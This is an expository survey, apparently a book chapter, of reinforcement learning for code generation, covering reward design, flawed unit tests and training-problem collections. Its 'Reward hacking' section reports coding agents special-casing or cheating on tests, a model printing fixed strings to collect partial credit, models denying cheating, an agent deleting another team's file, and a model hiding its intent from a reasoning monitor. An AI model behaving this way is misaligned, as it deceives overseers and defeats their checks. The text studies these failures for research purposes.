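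Liu and colleagues had an interest in showing that CodeRL was weak, but they say other users had also found a lower pass@1 and a higher pass@5 than the published scores. The sampling method probably explains part of the discrepancy, since beam search favours a model's most probable programs. If so, the gain that Le and colleagues measured may have been similar to the one in Karel, where reward improved the top-ranked program but not the range of problems the network could solve. However, one experiment by Le and colleagues is evidence against this. On competition problems, the reward-trained model's lead over the supervised one grew as the number of samples rose to 200, which they credited to exploration during training.

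### Rewarding programs that compile

Tests are not always available. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler reward of +1 if the code compiles and −1 if it doesn't. Its system, CompCoder, started from CodeGPT, a relative of GPT-2 trained on code, and updated it with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model.

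The main task was to complete the last 25 tokens of a Python function. CodeGPT's completions compiled 46.84% of the time, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 76.48%. The system also used a small classifier that learned to predict whether a completion would compile. It served as an extra training task for the model and was used to choose among five candidates. The classifier without reinforcement learning reached 81.96%, and the full system, which combined the two, reached 94.48%.

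A model can earn this reward with useless output. A file containing only spaces compiles, and so does a function that was already valid before the model added anything. Wang and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning readily exploits such cases, so they added a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the supervised model. They also counted blank outputs as failures when scoring. The completions did not become more similar to the original code, and Wang and colleagues concede that code that compiles may still be wrong.

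PPOCoder, from Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined ideas from both systems. It used PPO and a KL penalty, as CompCoder had, and the same four returns as CodeRL when tests were available. When there were no tests, it fell back on +1 or −1 for compiling. It also compared each program with a reference solution:

$$R = R_{cs} + R_{ast} + R_{dfg} - \beta R_{kl}$$

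The first term is the return from the compiler or the tests. The term $R_{ast}$ is the share of the reference program's syntax tree that also appears in the generated program. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest. The term $R_{dfg}$ is the share of matching data flows, the links that show which variables get their values from which others. The KL penalty, scaled by $\beta$, replaces CodeRL's imitation loss because Shojaee and colleagues suspected that more imitation led the model to memorise the APPS solutions.

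The two matching terms give the model something to learn from when every program fails, and they depend less on exact wording than a text comparison does. But they bring program aliasing back into the reward, because a correct program loses points if it solves the problem differently from the reference.

On a code completion task like CompCoder's, PPOCoder raised CodeT5's compilation rate from 52.14% to 97.68%. The share of completions that exactly matched the original code barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%. Code can be correct without matching the original, so some of the additional completions that compiled may have been correct, but these results give no evidence that they were.

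Experiments on translating between programming languages give better evidence that compilation can matter. Shojaee and colleagues trained on translation pairs without unit tests, then evaluated the models on separate functions that had them. Correct translations rose from 31.9% to 56.3%, while compile errors fell from 43.2% to 13.3%, so most of the translations that now compiled must have worked. This makes sense because the source program already contains the algorithm and the model only has to express it in another language, whereas in a contest problem the model must also find the algorithm.

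An experiment on MBPP, using models trained on APPS, shows that compilation can improve a lot with little gain in correctness. With only the test and compiler returns and the KL penalty, 71.2% of programs compiled and pass@1 was 16.4%. Adding the syntax-tree term raised compilation to 90.2%, but pass@1 only to 18.3%. Adding the data-flow term instead gave 75.4% compilation and a pass@1 of 21.2%. All the terms together gave 96.5% and 26.1%. The starting model had a pass@1 of only 3.4%, so these gains are much larger than CodeRL's. But that model was weak and its code compiled only half the time, which left many easy improvements.

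PPOCoder performed almost the same as CodeRL on APPS. Shojaee and colleagues report a pass@1 of 1.74% for PPOCoder and 1.71% for CodeRL without test-time repair, a difference of one or two problems in 5,000. Liu and colleagues also state that PPOCoder did not outperform CodeRL on this benchmark. PPOCoder's lead on MBPP is uncertain. Shojaee and colleagues report that it solved 68.2% of problems within 80 attempts, compared with CodeRL's published 63.0%, and attribute the difference to PPO and the KL penalty. But Liu and colleagues report 68.1% for CodeRL on the same measure, which would reduce PPOCoder's lead to 0.1 percentage points.

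CodeRL has at least three published pass@1 scores on APPS without repair: 2.20%, 1.71% and 1.30%. The differences between them are larger than the gain that any of the papers could claim for a new algorithm, so researchers in 2023 could not have identified the best update rule by comparing their reported scores.

### Can filtering mostly wrong programs help?

*RL as code* (2022), a blog post published that August, criticized the results Salesforce had announced for CodeRL, pointing out that the system solved only 40% of even the easiest problems with a thousand guesses. It argued that filtering can't help much when a generator's output is almost random, because almost none of the programs will be correct. The post said the remedy would be a model that writes fewer programs and gets more of them right, but that there was no obvious way to build one. It added that researchers had been combining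 program generators with testers since the 1970s.

Filtering cannot help when every sampled program is wrong, which was the case for most of APPS. Without repair, the reward-trained model found no correct program for about 82% of the problems in a thousand attempts each. Filtering helped a lot on the other 18%. When Le and colleagues filtered a thousand programs per problem with the example tests and submitted one of those that remained, they solved 7.71% of all problems, compared with 2.20% for a single unfiltered program. On introductory problems, the score rose from 6.2% to 16.3%.

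The measure "1@k" is the score of one program chosen from k after filtering, and the complete system reached 17.2% on introductory problems. *RL as code* seems to have misread 1@k as the score of the first program the model writes, and quoted about 7% for those problems. The model wrote at least one correct program for about 889 problems, but the selected program was correct for only about 386 of them. Better tests for filtering could have raised the score without any improvement in the model.

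Repair partly answers the objection because it creates programs that were not in the original batch. But it works best when a failed program is nearly right, and Liu and colleagues gained less from it than its inventors had. In their reimplementation, repair and refinement raised their own model's pass@1 from 1.45% to 3.27%, but its pass@1000 only from 19.92% to 20.32%.

The objection applies more strongly to the reward training itself. If 2% of a model's programs are correct, fifty samples contain one success on average, and CodeRL has to learn from the other 49 mainly by comparing kinds of failure. Le and colleagues' counts of test outcomes suggest that much of this training went into getting programs to compile. After reinforcement learning, fewer programs failed to compile and somewhat more passed, especially on introductory problems, but a larger share crashed while running.

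## Turning test results into a reward

Every system of this kind depends on ordinary software that takes the text the model wrote and returns a number. The learning algorithm has no other information about whether the model's program works, so training will reinforce any mistake this software makes.

### From text to number

*Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's paper on its first reasoning model, describes the software that graded the model's code. The model's answer must contain a code block in a set format. If the format is wrong, the reward is 0 and grading stops. Otherwise the answer earns 0.1, and the grader extracts the first code block. A C++ program has ten seconds to compile. The grader then picks 20 of the problem's tests at random, runs the program on each, and compares the result with the expected output. Each run may take up to four seconds and use up to 300 megabytes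 of memory. The program earns another 0.9 only if it passes all 20 tests. All attempts at the same problem are graded on the same 20 tests. This matters because training compares the attempts with each other, and an attempt that drew easier tests would look like a better program.

The time limit keeps an infinite loop from holding up training. It also rules out slow algorithms, which contest problems forbid anyway. The program must run in isolation too. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements the whole procedure in about twenty lines of Python. It saves the program and its tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests as a separate process, and returns 1 if they all pass within three seconds. According to its comments, a real system also needs a hardened sandbox and resource limits, and must block network access.

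Besides improving security, a separate process protects training from crashes. While building their system RLTF, Liu and colleagues found that some generated programs crashed with a segmentation fault, a memory error that Python's normal error handling cannot catch. The crash froze the test code supplied with APPS, so no more training samples arrived. The researchers solved this by running all the tests in separate processes.

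### All the tests or some of them

The simplest reward is all or nothing: 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0. The main alternative is the fraction of tests passed. If a problem has $K$ tests, and $s_k(W)$ is 1 when program $W$ passes test $k$ and 0 when it fails, the fraction is

$$r_{\text{frac}}(W) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(W)$$

Rewarding a program only when it passes every test is closer to what the user wants, but the reward is sparse. If the reward is instead the fraction of tests passed, a program that passes six tests gets a higher reward than one that passes five, so the model can learn from a problem it has never solved.

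Researchers have tried many ways of turning the fraction of tests passed into a reward. In *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) wanted the first success to count most, so they multiplied the square root of the fraction by 50. They gave −10 to code that did not compile. For a problem with three tests, the first test passed is worth 28.9 points and the last only 9.2. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the most weight to the last test instead, by adding a bonus of 2 to the fraction when every test passes. Going from four tests out of five to all five raises the reward from 0.8 to 3.

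Others grade by the kind of failure, as CodeRL did. The scale in *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program also runs without crashing and 0.6 if it prints anything. The last 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests passed. Papers differ on how to rank the failures. In *From Reasoning to Code* (2025), a model learning to write Prolog, a logic programming language, gets −1 for a wrong answer, −0.5 for a syntax error and −0.1 for running out of time. CodeRL treated a wrong answer as the mildest failure. On the Prolog scale, a model that can't solve a problem is penalized least for writing a program that never finishes.

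The fraction of tests passed can also favour a program that is further from correct, because tests are rarely equally hard. Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list, which is 4 for [3, −5, 4, −1]. Eight of the ten tests use lists of positive numbers, for which the best run is the whole list. Program A adds up the whole list, so it passes those eight tests and gets 0.8. Program B uses a correct algorithm, but its loop stops one number too early. It leaves out the last number and so fails all eight easy tests, passes one of the other two, and gets 0.1. If the baseline is their average of 0.45, the update makes A more likely and B less likely, even though B needs only a tiny correction and A needs a different algorithm. The all-or-nothing reward would give both programs 0, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

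*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards while keeping everything else the same. The study trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 problems, with 16 attempts per problem in each batch. In the main experiment, the pass-rate reward gave faster progress at first, but the final pass@1 scores were almost identical, at 40.9% with the pass-rate reward and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. The all-or-nothing reward scored higher on pass@16, with 57.6% against 55.6%, and was also 1.7 to 2.3 points higher on that measure in the three other combinations of model and algorithm. The two runs in the main experiment had different outcomes on only 97 training problems.

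The fraction of tests passed did provide more information. Among groups of attempts whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% had at least three different values. Li and colleagues think that much of this information was misleading. The fraction rewarded brute-force programs and programs that fitted only the given tests, and it penalised some that were nearly correct. When no attempt passed every test, the updates conflicted and tended to cancel out. Giving harder tests more weight did not help. Neither did using the fraction for the first third of training and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward.

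However, the main model in this comparison could solve about three quarters of its training problems in at least one attempt. The 2022 models solved far fewer, and the experiment does not rule out that partial credit would have helped them start learning.

Partial credit can also teach a model to collect partial rewards instead of solving the problem. In an experiment for *Agnostics* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learning the language Lua received 0.2 for any program that ran to the end but printed the wrong output. Its partial rewards soon rose faster than its full ones. It often called its answer a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string. It also solved fewer problems than a comparison model from the same project. *COBALT* (2026) trains models to improve a program over several attempts. In its early trials, rewarding the fraction of tests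 passed taught the models to keep writing partly correct programs, so the researchers replaced the fraction with a reward that rises in stages.

### RLTF and the faulty line

CodeRL used a second network to guess which tokens deserved the credit or blame. But when a Python program crashes, the error message usually names a line. RLTF, which stands for reinforcement learning from unit test feedback, uses this information. Liu and colleagues wrote its basic loss as

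$$L = -R \sum_{t=S}^{E} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, D)$$

where $S$ and $E$ mark the first and last tokens that the reward $R$ applies to. RLTF adds up three losses of this form. The coarse one applies CodeRL's scale to the whole program. The fine one applies a penalty of −0.3 to the part that caused an error, and the adaptive one depends on the fraction of tests passed:

$$R_{\text{adaptive}} = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed}}$$

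A program that passes half its tests therefore gets 0.35.

For the fine penalty, Liu and colleagues sorted Python's error types by hand. For most errors, such as an undefined name, a division by zero or an index beyond the end of a list, the penalty applies to the tokens of the reported line. A timeout or endless recursion usually comes from the program's overall logic, so the penalty applies to every token. It also applies to every token when the model causes a syntax error by reaching its length limit before finishing. Bad indentation and unclosed triple quotes receive no fine penalty, since the cause could be almost anywhere.

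A single line has few tokens, so RLTF multiplies the line's penalty by the program's length divided by the line's length. In a program of 120 tokens with a faulty line of 8, each token on that line gets 15 times the usual weight. The total penalty is the same as if it had covered the whole program.

The coarse and adaptive losses also subtract the reward of the best program the model has written for that problem so far, so a new program must score higher than that to earn a positive reward. Like CodeRL, RLTF keeps training the model to imitate reference solutions. CodeRL trained on programs sampled in advance, while RLTF generated new ones throughout training. Three machines generated programs while a fourth trained the model on the latest 6,400, and the run took about a day.

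Adding the rewards one at a time to the 770-million-parameter CodeT5 gave these scores on APPS:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.30% | 4.68% | 17.80% |
| Add the coarse reward | 1.37% | 4.92% | 18.31% |
| Add the penalty on the faulty part | 1.41% | 5.10% | 19.32% |
| Add the fraction of tests passed | 1.45% | 5.21% | 19.92% |

The total gain at pass@1 is seven or eight problems out of 5,000, which means little by itself. The gain at pass@1000 is 106 problems, and the fine-grained penalty accounts for about half of it. A larger model, CodeGen with 2.7 billion parameters, improved from 1.64% to 2.04% at pass@1 and from 21.44% to 23.96% at pass@1000. Without further training, the RLTF version of CodeT5 scored 30.4% at pass@1 on MBPP, compared with 25.7% for CodeRL and 26.1% for PPOCoder.

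The size of the penalty hardly mattered. Values from −0.1 to −0.5 gave a pass@1 between 1.36% and 1.40%, compared with 1.31% for a value of zero. New programs seem to have helped at least as much as the detailed feedback. With only the coarse reward, switching from programs collected in advance to new ones raised pass@1 from 1.29% to 1.37%, while adding the fine and adaptive rewards to the old programs raised it only to 1.34%. Sampling more freely during training also helped, probably because it gave the model more kinds of mistakes to learn from.

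A program can crash on a different line from the one with the mistake. If it wrongly sets a variable to zero on line 3 and divides by it on line 9, the error message points to line 9. When a program runs normally but prints the wrong answer, there is no error message. This limitation showed up in the results of RLTF training, after which fewer of CodeGen's programs crashed and more passed, but a larger share ran to the end and gave wrong answers. Liu and colleagues concluded that errors of meaning remained harder to fix than errors that stop a program. Their list of error types would also need redoing for any language other than Python.

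### When an incorrect program passes

Even the all-or-nothing reward depends on the tests being thorough. DeepMind checked this while building AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. For *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), its researchers chose 50 problems per dataset that a 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved, and examined one passing program for each by hand:

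| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passed but incorrect | Passed but incorrect or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The team assembled the CodeContests dataset for AlphaCode. With 50 programs per dataset, chance alone could move the APPS figure by more than ten points in either direction. The model also had 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem, which gave incorrect programs many chances to pass the tests, so the rate may be lower for a model's first attempts.

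Such errors do the most damage when correct programs are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests wrongly pass only 1% of the incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 99 incorrect ones will pass. The tests classify 99% of the programs correctly, but about half the reward goes to programs that don't work. CodeRL and RLTF both trained on APPS with models whose programs passed the tests about 2% of the time or less, so much of what they reinforced may have been wrong.

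The AlphaCode team reduced the problem by generating more tests. They altered existing inputs slightly, such as by changing a number by one or swapping two characters in a string. They then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected answer. They also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass those. These steps cut the share of incorrect programs from 62% to 4%, but were much less effective against slow programs, which still made up 42% of those examined.

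A large set of tests helps only if the grader runs it. Mistral's procedure picks 20 tests at random, so if only one of 200 tests exposes a mistake, the grader will run that test one time in ten.

Tests can also fail a correct program because the expected output is wrong. For *Magistral*, Mistral ran the available solutions to each problem on all its tests and discarded the tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. If the solutions mostly agreed but none matched the expected output, Mistral assumed the test was wrong and replaced the expected output with the solutions' most common output.

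### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task, a problem researchers knew well from games and robotics. An incorrect program may pass the tests by accident the first time, but the update then makes similar programs more likely.

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players. A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using the judgments of people who watched short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The boat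 agent earned its points within the game's rules, but the points were a poor measure of racing, whereas the robot was rewarded because people misjudged what they saw. A coding reward can fail in both ways, because its tests may be too narrow and any reviewer may be mistaken.

The simplest hack in code is special-casing, in which a program checks for the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them. Showing the model the tests makes this more likely. MBPP's standard prompt includes all three tests, and Liu and colleagues noticed that this sometimes encouraged hard-coded answers. They kept the prompt so that their scores could be compared with earlier ones.

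Recent models sometimes do the same even when told not to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer. Every correct program failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests or changing them, and invited the model to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

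When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a similar condition without it. When agents could see a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted, 94% cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials with such a record. The experiment shows that a model that usually follows a rule may break it after learning what the grader accepts, and reinforcement learning gives a model that information thousands of times. Vaid did not train any of these models, so the experiment does not show how they acquired the tendency to cheat.

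Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare agents from many developers on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Such large differences between models from one developer suggest that training by reward doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, although the scores don't show which part of the training made the difference. The measure also covers more than gaming unit tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

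The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it examined on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating here means attempting to get round the rules, such as by searching the internet for the answer. Cheating rates from different tests are not interchangeable, because each test defines cheating differently and offers different opportunities for it.

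### How well the remedies work

Hiding the tests is the most obvious precaution, because a model cannot write a program that singles out inputs it has never seen. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this in the experiments. Hidden tests would stop the kind of cheating Vaid measured, but a model could still collect partial credit with a fixed output, as in the Lua experiment, or learn that a weak set of tests lets some kinds of wrong programs through.

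The evidence for better tests is stronger. AlphaCode's team measured the drop from 62% to 4% in its dataset directly on incorrect programs, and the same tests would keep many shortcuts from earning reward during training. But when the team measured the 4%, nobody had trained a model to exploit those tests. A model trained against them for thousands of updates may find gaps that ordinary sampling misses.

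A second model can read the program and judge whether it solves the problem. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Its usefulness also depends on how many honest programs it approves, since a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every cheat. The rejections did not stop the cheating from spreading. After seeing the cheat in the team's record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 of the 172 agents that came next cheated too.

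Judges can also read the model's reasoning or ask the model whether it cheated. The UK institute tried both and found that each missed some cases. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. The institute therefore still reviews records of what agents did by hand before it publishes scores, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) has urged other evaluators to check transcripts for cheating.

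Using a judge to compute the reward is riskier than using it to check a finished model, because training then pushes the model to satisfy the judge. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which a monitor could detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading the model's reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to.

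## Choosing the problems to train on

Self-play gives a Go program an endless supply of games at its own level, but somebody has to write or collect every programming problem. Each problem needs a clear statement, tests that separate correct programs from incorrect ones, and a difficulty at which the model succeeds only some of the time. There must also be many problems, because a model trained repeatedly on the same few may memorise them.

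### The early collections

Researchers had few public collections to choose from in the first years:

| Collection | Year | Training problems | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 2021 | 374 | short beginners' tasks written for the collection |
| APPS | 2021 | 5,000 | Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces |
| CodeContests | 2022 | more than 12,000 | Codeforces and older public datasets |
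| TACO | 2023 | about 25,400 | four contest and practice sites, plus APPS, CodeContests and one other dataset |

Several students spent six months assembling APPS. Its training half contains 2,639 introductory, 2,000 interview-level and only 361 competition-level problems. It also has far fewer tests than the evaluation half. Hendrycks and colleagues report 131,777 tests in total and an average of 21.2 for each of the 5,000 evaluation problems, which leaves about five for each training problem. CodeRL and RLTF based their rewards on these training tests, so incorrect programs probably passed all their tests more often in training than in evaluation.

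This is because contest websites keep most of their tests secret. Li, Fu and colleagues (2023) point out in *TACO* that most APPS problems have only the one or two tests printed in the problem statement. For their own collection, they had GPT-4 write more test inputs and checked them against 30 correct solutions, as AlphaCode's team had done. TACO's training problems average 51.6 tests each.

Contest problems and their solutions are all over the internet, so test problems can easily leak into a model's training data. A model that has seen a solution can reproduce it, in which case its score measures memory. To limit this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed GitHub repositories with keywords that suggested an overlap with the test problems before training their GPT-2 models on code, but nobody had done the same for GPT-Neo. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes splitting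 the CodeContests data by date, so that every training problem was older than every evaluation problem.

Collections can also overlap. By Li and colleagues' count, 37.8% of TACO's 26,443 problems are also in APPS, which amounts to nearly 10,000 problems, or almost all of APPS. At most 5,000 of these can be in the training half of APPS and at most 1,000 in TACO's test set, so at least about 4,000 APPS test problems must be in TACO's training set. A model trained on TACO and tested on APPS is therefore tested mostly on problems it was trained on.

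### Problems of the right difficulty

A large collection can still teach a model very little. Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times, each attempt earns 1 or 0, and the baseline is the average reward of the 16, as in the update rule GRPO. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the baseline and the model learns nothing, just as when CodeRL's two programs tied. When the model solves the problem with probability $p$, the chance that the 16 attempts include both outcomes is

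$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

The table's second column gives that chance for several success rates. The third gives how many problems the model would have to attempt, 16 times each, to fill a batch with 512 mixed groups.

| Success rate $p$ | Chance of a mixed group | Problems needed for 512 mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.3% | about 160,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | about 3,400 |
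| 0.05 | 56% | about 910 |
| 0.2 | 97% | about 530 |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 512 |
| 0.99 | 15% | about 3,400 |

The first row shows Codex's success rate on the competition problems in APPS, which was 0.02% on first attempts. At that rate, 16 attempts at each of the 361 competition problems in the training half would produce 5,776 programs and about one mixed group. Even this is slightly optimistic, because Codex's successes were concentrated on a few easier problems, and several successes in the same group still give only one mixed group. Codex never solved most of the problems in a thousand attempts.

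The last row matters more for recent models. A problem that the model nearly always solves is as likely to be useless as one it nearly always fails, so a fixed collection becomes less useful as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports this in training on mathematics. The model solved a growing share of the problems on all 16 attempts, which left fewer useful problems in each batch and made the updates noisier.

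The remedy in *DAPO* is dynamic sampling. The system draws problems, has the model attempt each one 16 times, and discards every problem on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. It repeats this until the remaining problems fill a batch, then updates the model. This takes more attempts per update, but the model reached the same score sooner. Adding dynamic sampling raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five changes compared. It was the last change added, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped without the others.

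Dynamic sampling avoids useless updates, but it doesn't help the model learn from hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, dynamic sampling with 16 attempts discards it 85% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this pushes training towards moderately difficult problems and may limit progress at the edge of the model's ability, so it adapts the number of attempts to each problem. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard problems, so that the model learns more from each one. Neither approach helps if the success rate is effectively zero, as it usually was in 2021.

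### Writing tests for existing functions

There is far more code online than there are contest problems, but most of it comes without tests in a usable form. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex team created tests using the automatic checks that many open-source projects run whenever someone changes the code. The team ran these checks, recorded each function's inputs and outputs, and turned the recorded pairs into unit tests, which gave about 40,000 problems. Another 10,000 came from contest and interview-practice websites, where the team collected some of the tests by submitting wrong solutions.

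Chen and colleagues then let Codex attempt each problem 100 times and dropped those it never solved, since they were either too hard or badly specified. They used the remaining problems only for imitation. But OpenAI had up to ten times as many training problems as APPS, so it was probably less short of them than outside researchers were.

Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues, whose reward favoured the first test passed, wanted more problems specifically for reinforcement learning. They began with 100,000 Java functions from GitHub, each with an English description. They chose Java because programmers must declare the type of every input, which makes it easier to generate valid tests automatically. To generate the tests, they used an existing tool, EvoSuite, which runs the functions. They discarded functions that had fewer than two tests or whose tests all had the same outcome, and converted the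 remaining tests to Python.

They didn't need to translate the functions themselves, because reward training requires only a description, a function header and tests. This left 5,572 problems. Their 300-million-parameter model tried each one 100 times, and they kept the 2,229 it solved at least once.

The results show how much the type of problem matters:

| Training problems | MBPP pass@1 | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 |
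|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.6% | 15.8% | 38.5% |
| 374 from MBPP | 25.5% | 17.4% | 40.2% |
| 2,229 generated | 18.9% | 17.2% | 39.4% |
| Both sets | 23.6% | 17.8% | 45.9% |

Gorinski and colleagues highlight an improvement of up to 9.9 percentage points, which is the MBPP result in the second row and involved none of the generated problems. The generated set was six times as large as the set of MBPP problems but produced a third of the gain on MBPP. Adding the generated problems to the MBPP problems lowered pass@1, though giving them less weight recovered about half of the loss.

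The generated problems look better on HumanEval, which doesn't favor either training set. Each set alone gave about the same small gain at pass@1, and the two together did best, especially at pass@100. The difference at pass@100 is only about nine problems out of 163, so it could easily be luck, but more varied training problems may plausibly have helped the model find more varied solutions.

Tests produced in this way record what the original function did, even when that doesn't match its description, and more filtering cannot fully fix this. If a function is described as returning the largest value in a list but actually returns the last one, a solution has to return the last one to pass. Requiring the model to solve each problem at least once in 100 attempts removes many such cases, since a model that follows the description will fail, but it also removes valid problems that are hard.

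### DeepCoder and the supply of contest problems

By 2025, models could solve enough contest problems for reward training to work well, but existing problem collections were often unsuitable. Luo, Tan and colleagues, from the Berkeley group Agentica and the company Together AI, tried several while training DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model. Problems from the practice site LeetCode were too easy for the model, as were those in *KodCode*, a collection of machine-written questions, solutions and tests that Xu, Liu and colleagues had validated automatically. Other collections had wrong or missing tests, which produced misleading rewards that eventually made training unstable.

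They therefore assembled their own set. The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* lists its sources as about 7,500 problems from a checked version of TACO, 16,000 from SYNTHETIC-1, and 600 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent contest problems. Each problem needed an official solution that passed all its tests. The team also removed duplicates and any problem with fewer than five tests, according to *Open, Compact Code Generator*.

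Agentica chose not to use dynamic sampling, because generating attempts and then discarding them slowed training. It measured the difficulty of some of the problems in advance and removed those outside a suitable range. This takes less compute, but the measurements go out of date as the model improves.

Training DeepCoder took two and a half weeks on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. The starting model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that had already learned to reason by imitating the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored 53.0% on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025. After training, DeepCoder scored 60.6%, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini on its lowest setting. The LiveCodeBench problems in the training set dated from July 2024 or earlier, which guards against test problems leaking into training from that source.

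DeepCoder's gain over its starting model depended on how long its answers could be. Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* reports a lead of 7.6 points with a limit of 64,000 tokens and 4.9 points with a limit of 32,000. At 16,000 tokens, DeepCoder scored 4.6 points lower than the starting model because the limit cut off many of its long answers. Agentica also changed the update rule and lengthened the answers in stages during training, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the choice of problems.

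Nous Research trained *NousCoder-14B* on the same 24,000 problems, starting from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. That model already solved about 10,000 of them on every attempt, so more than 40% of a carefully filtered collection was useless for training it. Whether a problem is suitable depends partly on the model, so filtering by difficulty needs to be repeated for every new model. Nous Research recommends dropping the always-solved problems at the start, then dropping others as the model masters them.

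Knowing how difficult each problem was helped the team debug its training set-up. It picked 64 problems that the model solved on some attempts but not all, and trained on only those. If the training reward did not soon rise, something was wrong with the set-up. Working and broken runs were harder to tell apart when the model trained on the whole collection.

Training raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 60.8% to 63.4% with answers of up to about 40,000 tokens, and to 67.9% with double that limit during testing. The model's developer, a former competitive programmer, estimated that this matched an improvement in contest rating that took him nearly two years as a teenager. The model needed only four days but trained on 24,000 problems, while he had solved about 1,000. He also thinks that the 24,000 are a large part of all available contest problems with usable tests, and that the total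 on the internet is of the same order of magnitude. If so, searching harder cannot make the collection ten times larger. Models could invent new problems, though he thinks they are still bad at this, or they could train on ordinary software tasks instead of contest problems.

### Tasks from code repositories

A repository is a project's collection of files together with the history of its changes. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on empty files, and a developer submits a fix with a new test. The history now contains a complete training task. The report is the problem statement, the project just before the fix is the starting point, and the new test checks the answer. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, consists of such tasks. SWE-smith instead inserts bugs into working projects and keeps those that make existing tests fail, which yields more than 80,000 tasks.

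These methods have ended the shortage of raw material. In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced a combined library of about 365,000 tasks from 23 collections, including some 198,000 in software engineering. (The others involve work in a command-line terminal or research on the web.)

Many of the original tasks were broken, however. Prime Intellect, which sells computing services for AI training, checked several collections to see whether each task's tests failed on the unchanged code and passed after the developers' own fix, with up to ten retries to catch tests whose results varied between runs. In R2E-Gym, 4,522 of 4,578 tasks passed both checks, but in Multi-SWE only 2,232 of 4,703 did. SWE-rebench V2 shrank from 32,079 tasks to 6,275, partly because the software environments for entire programming languages didn't work. Some tasks counted as solved before the model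 had changed anything, so every attempt would have earned full reward.

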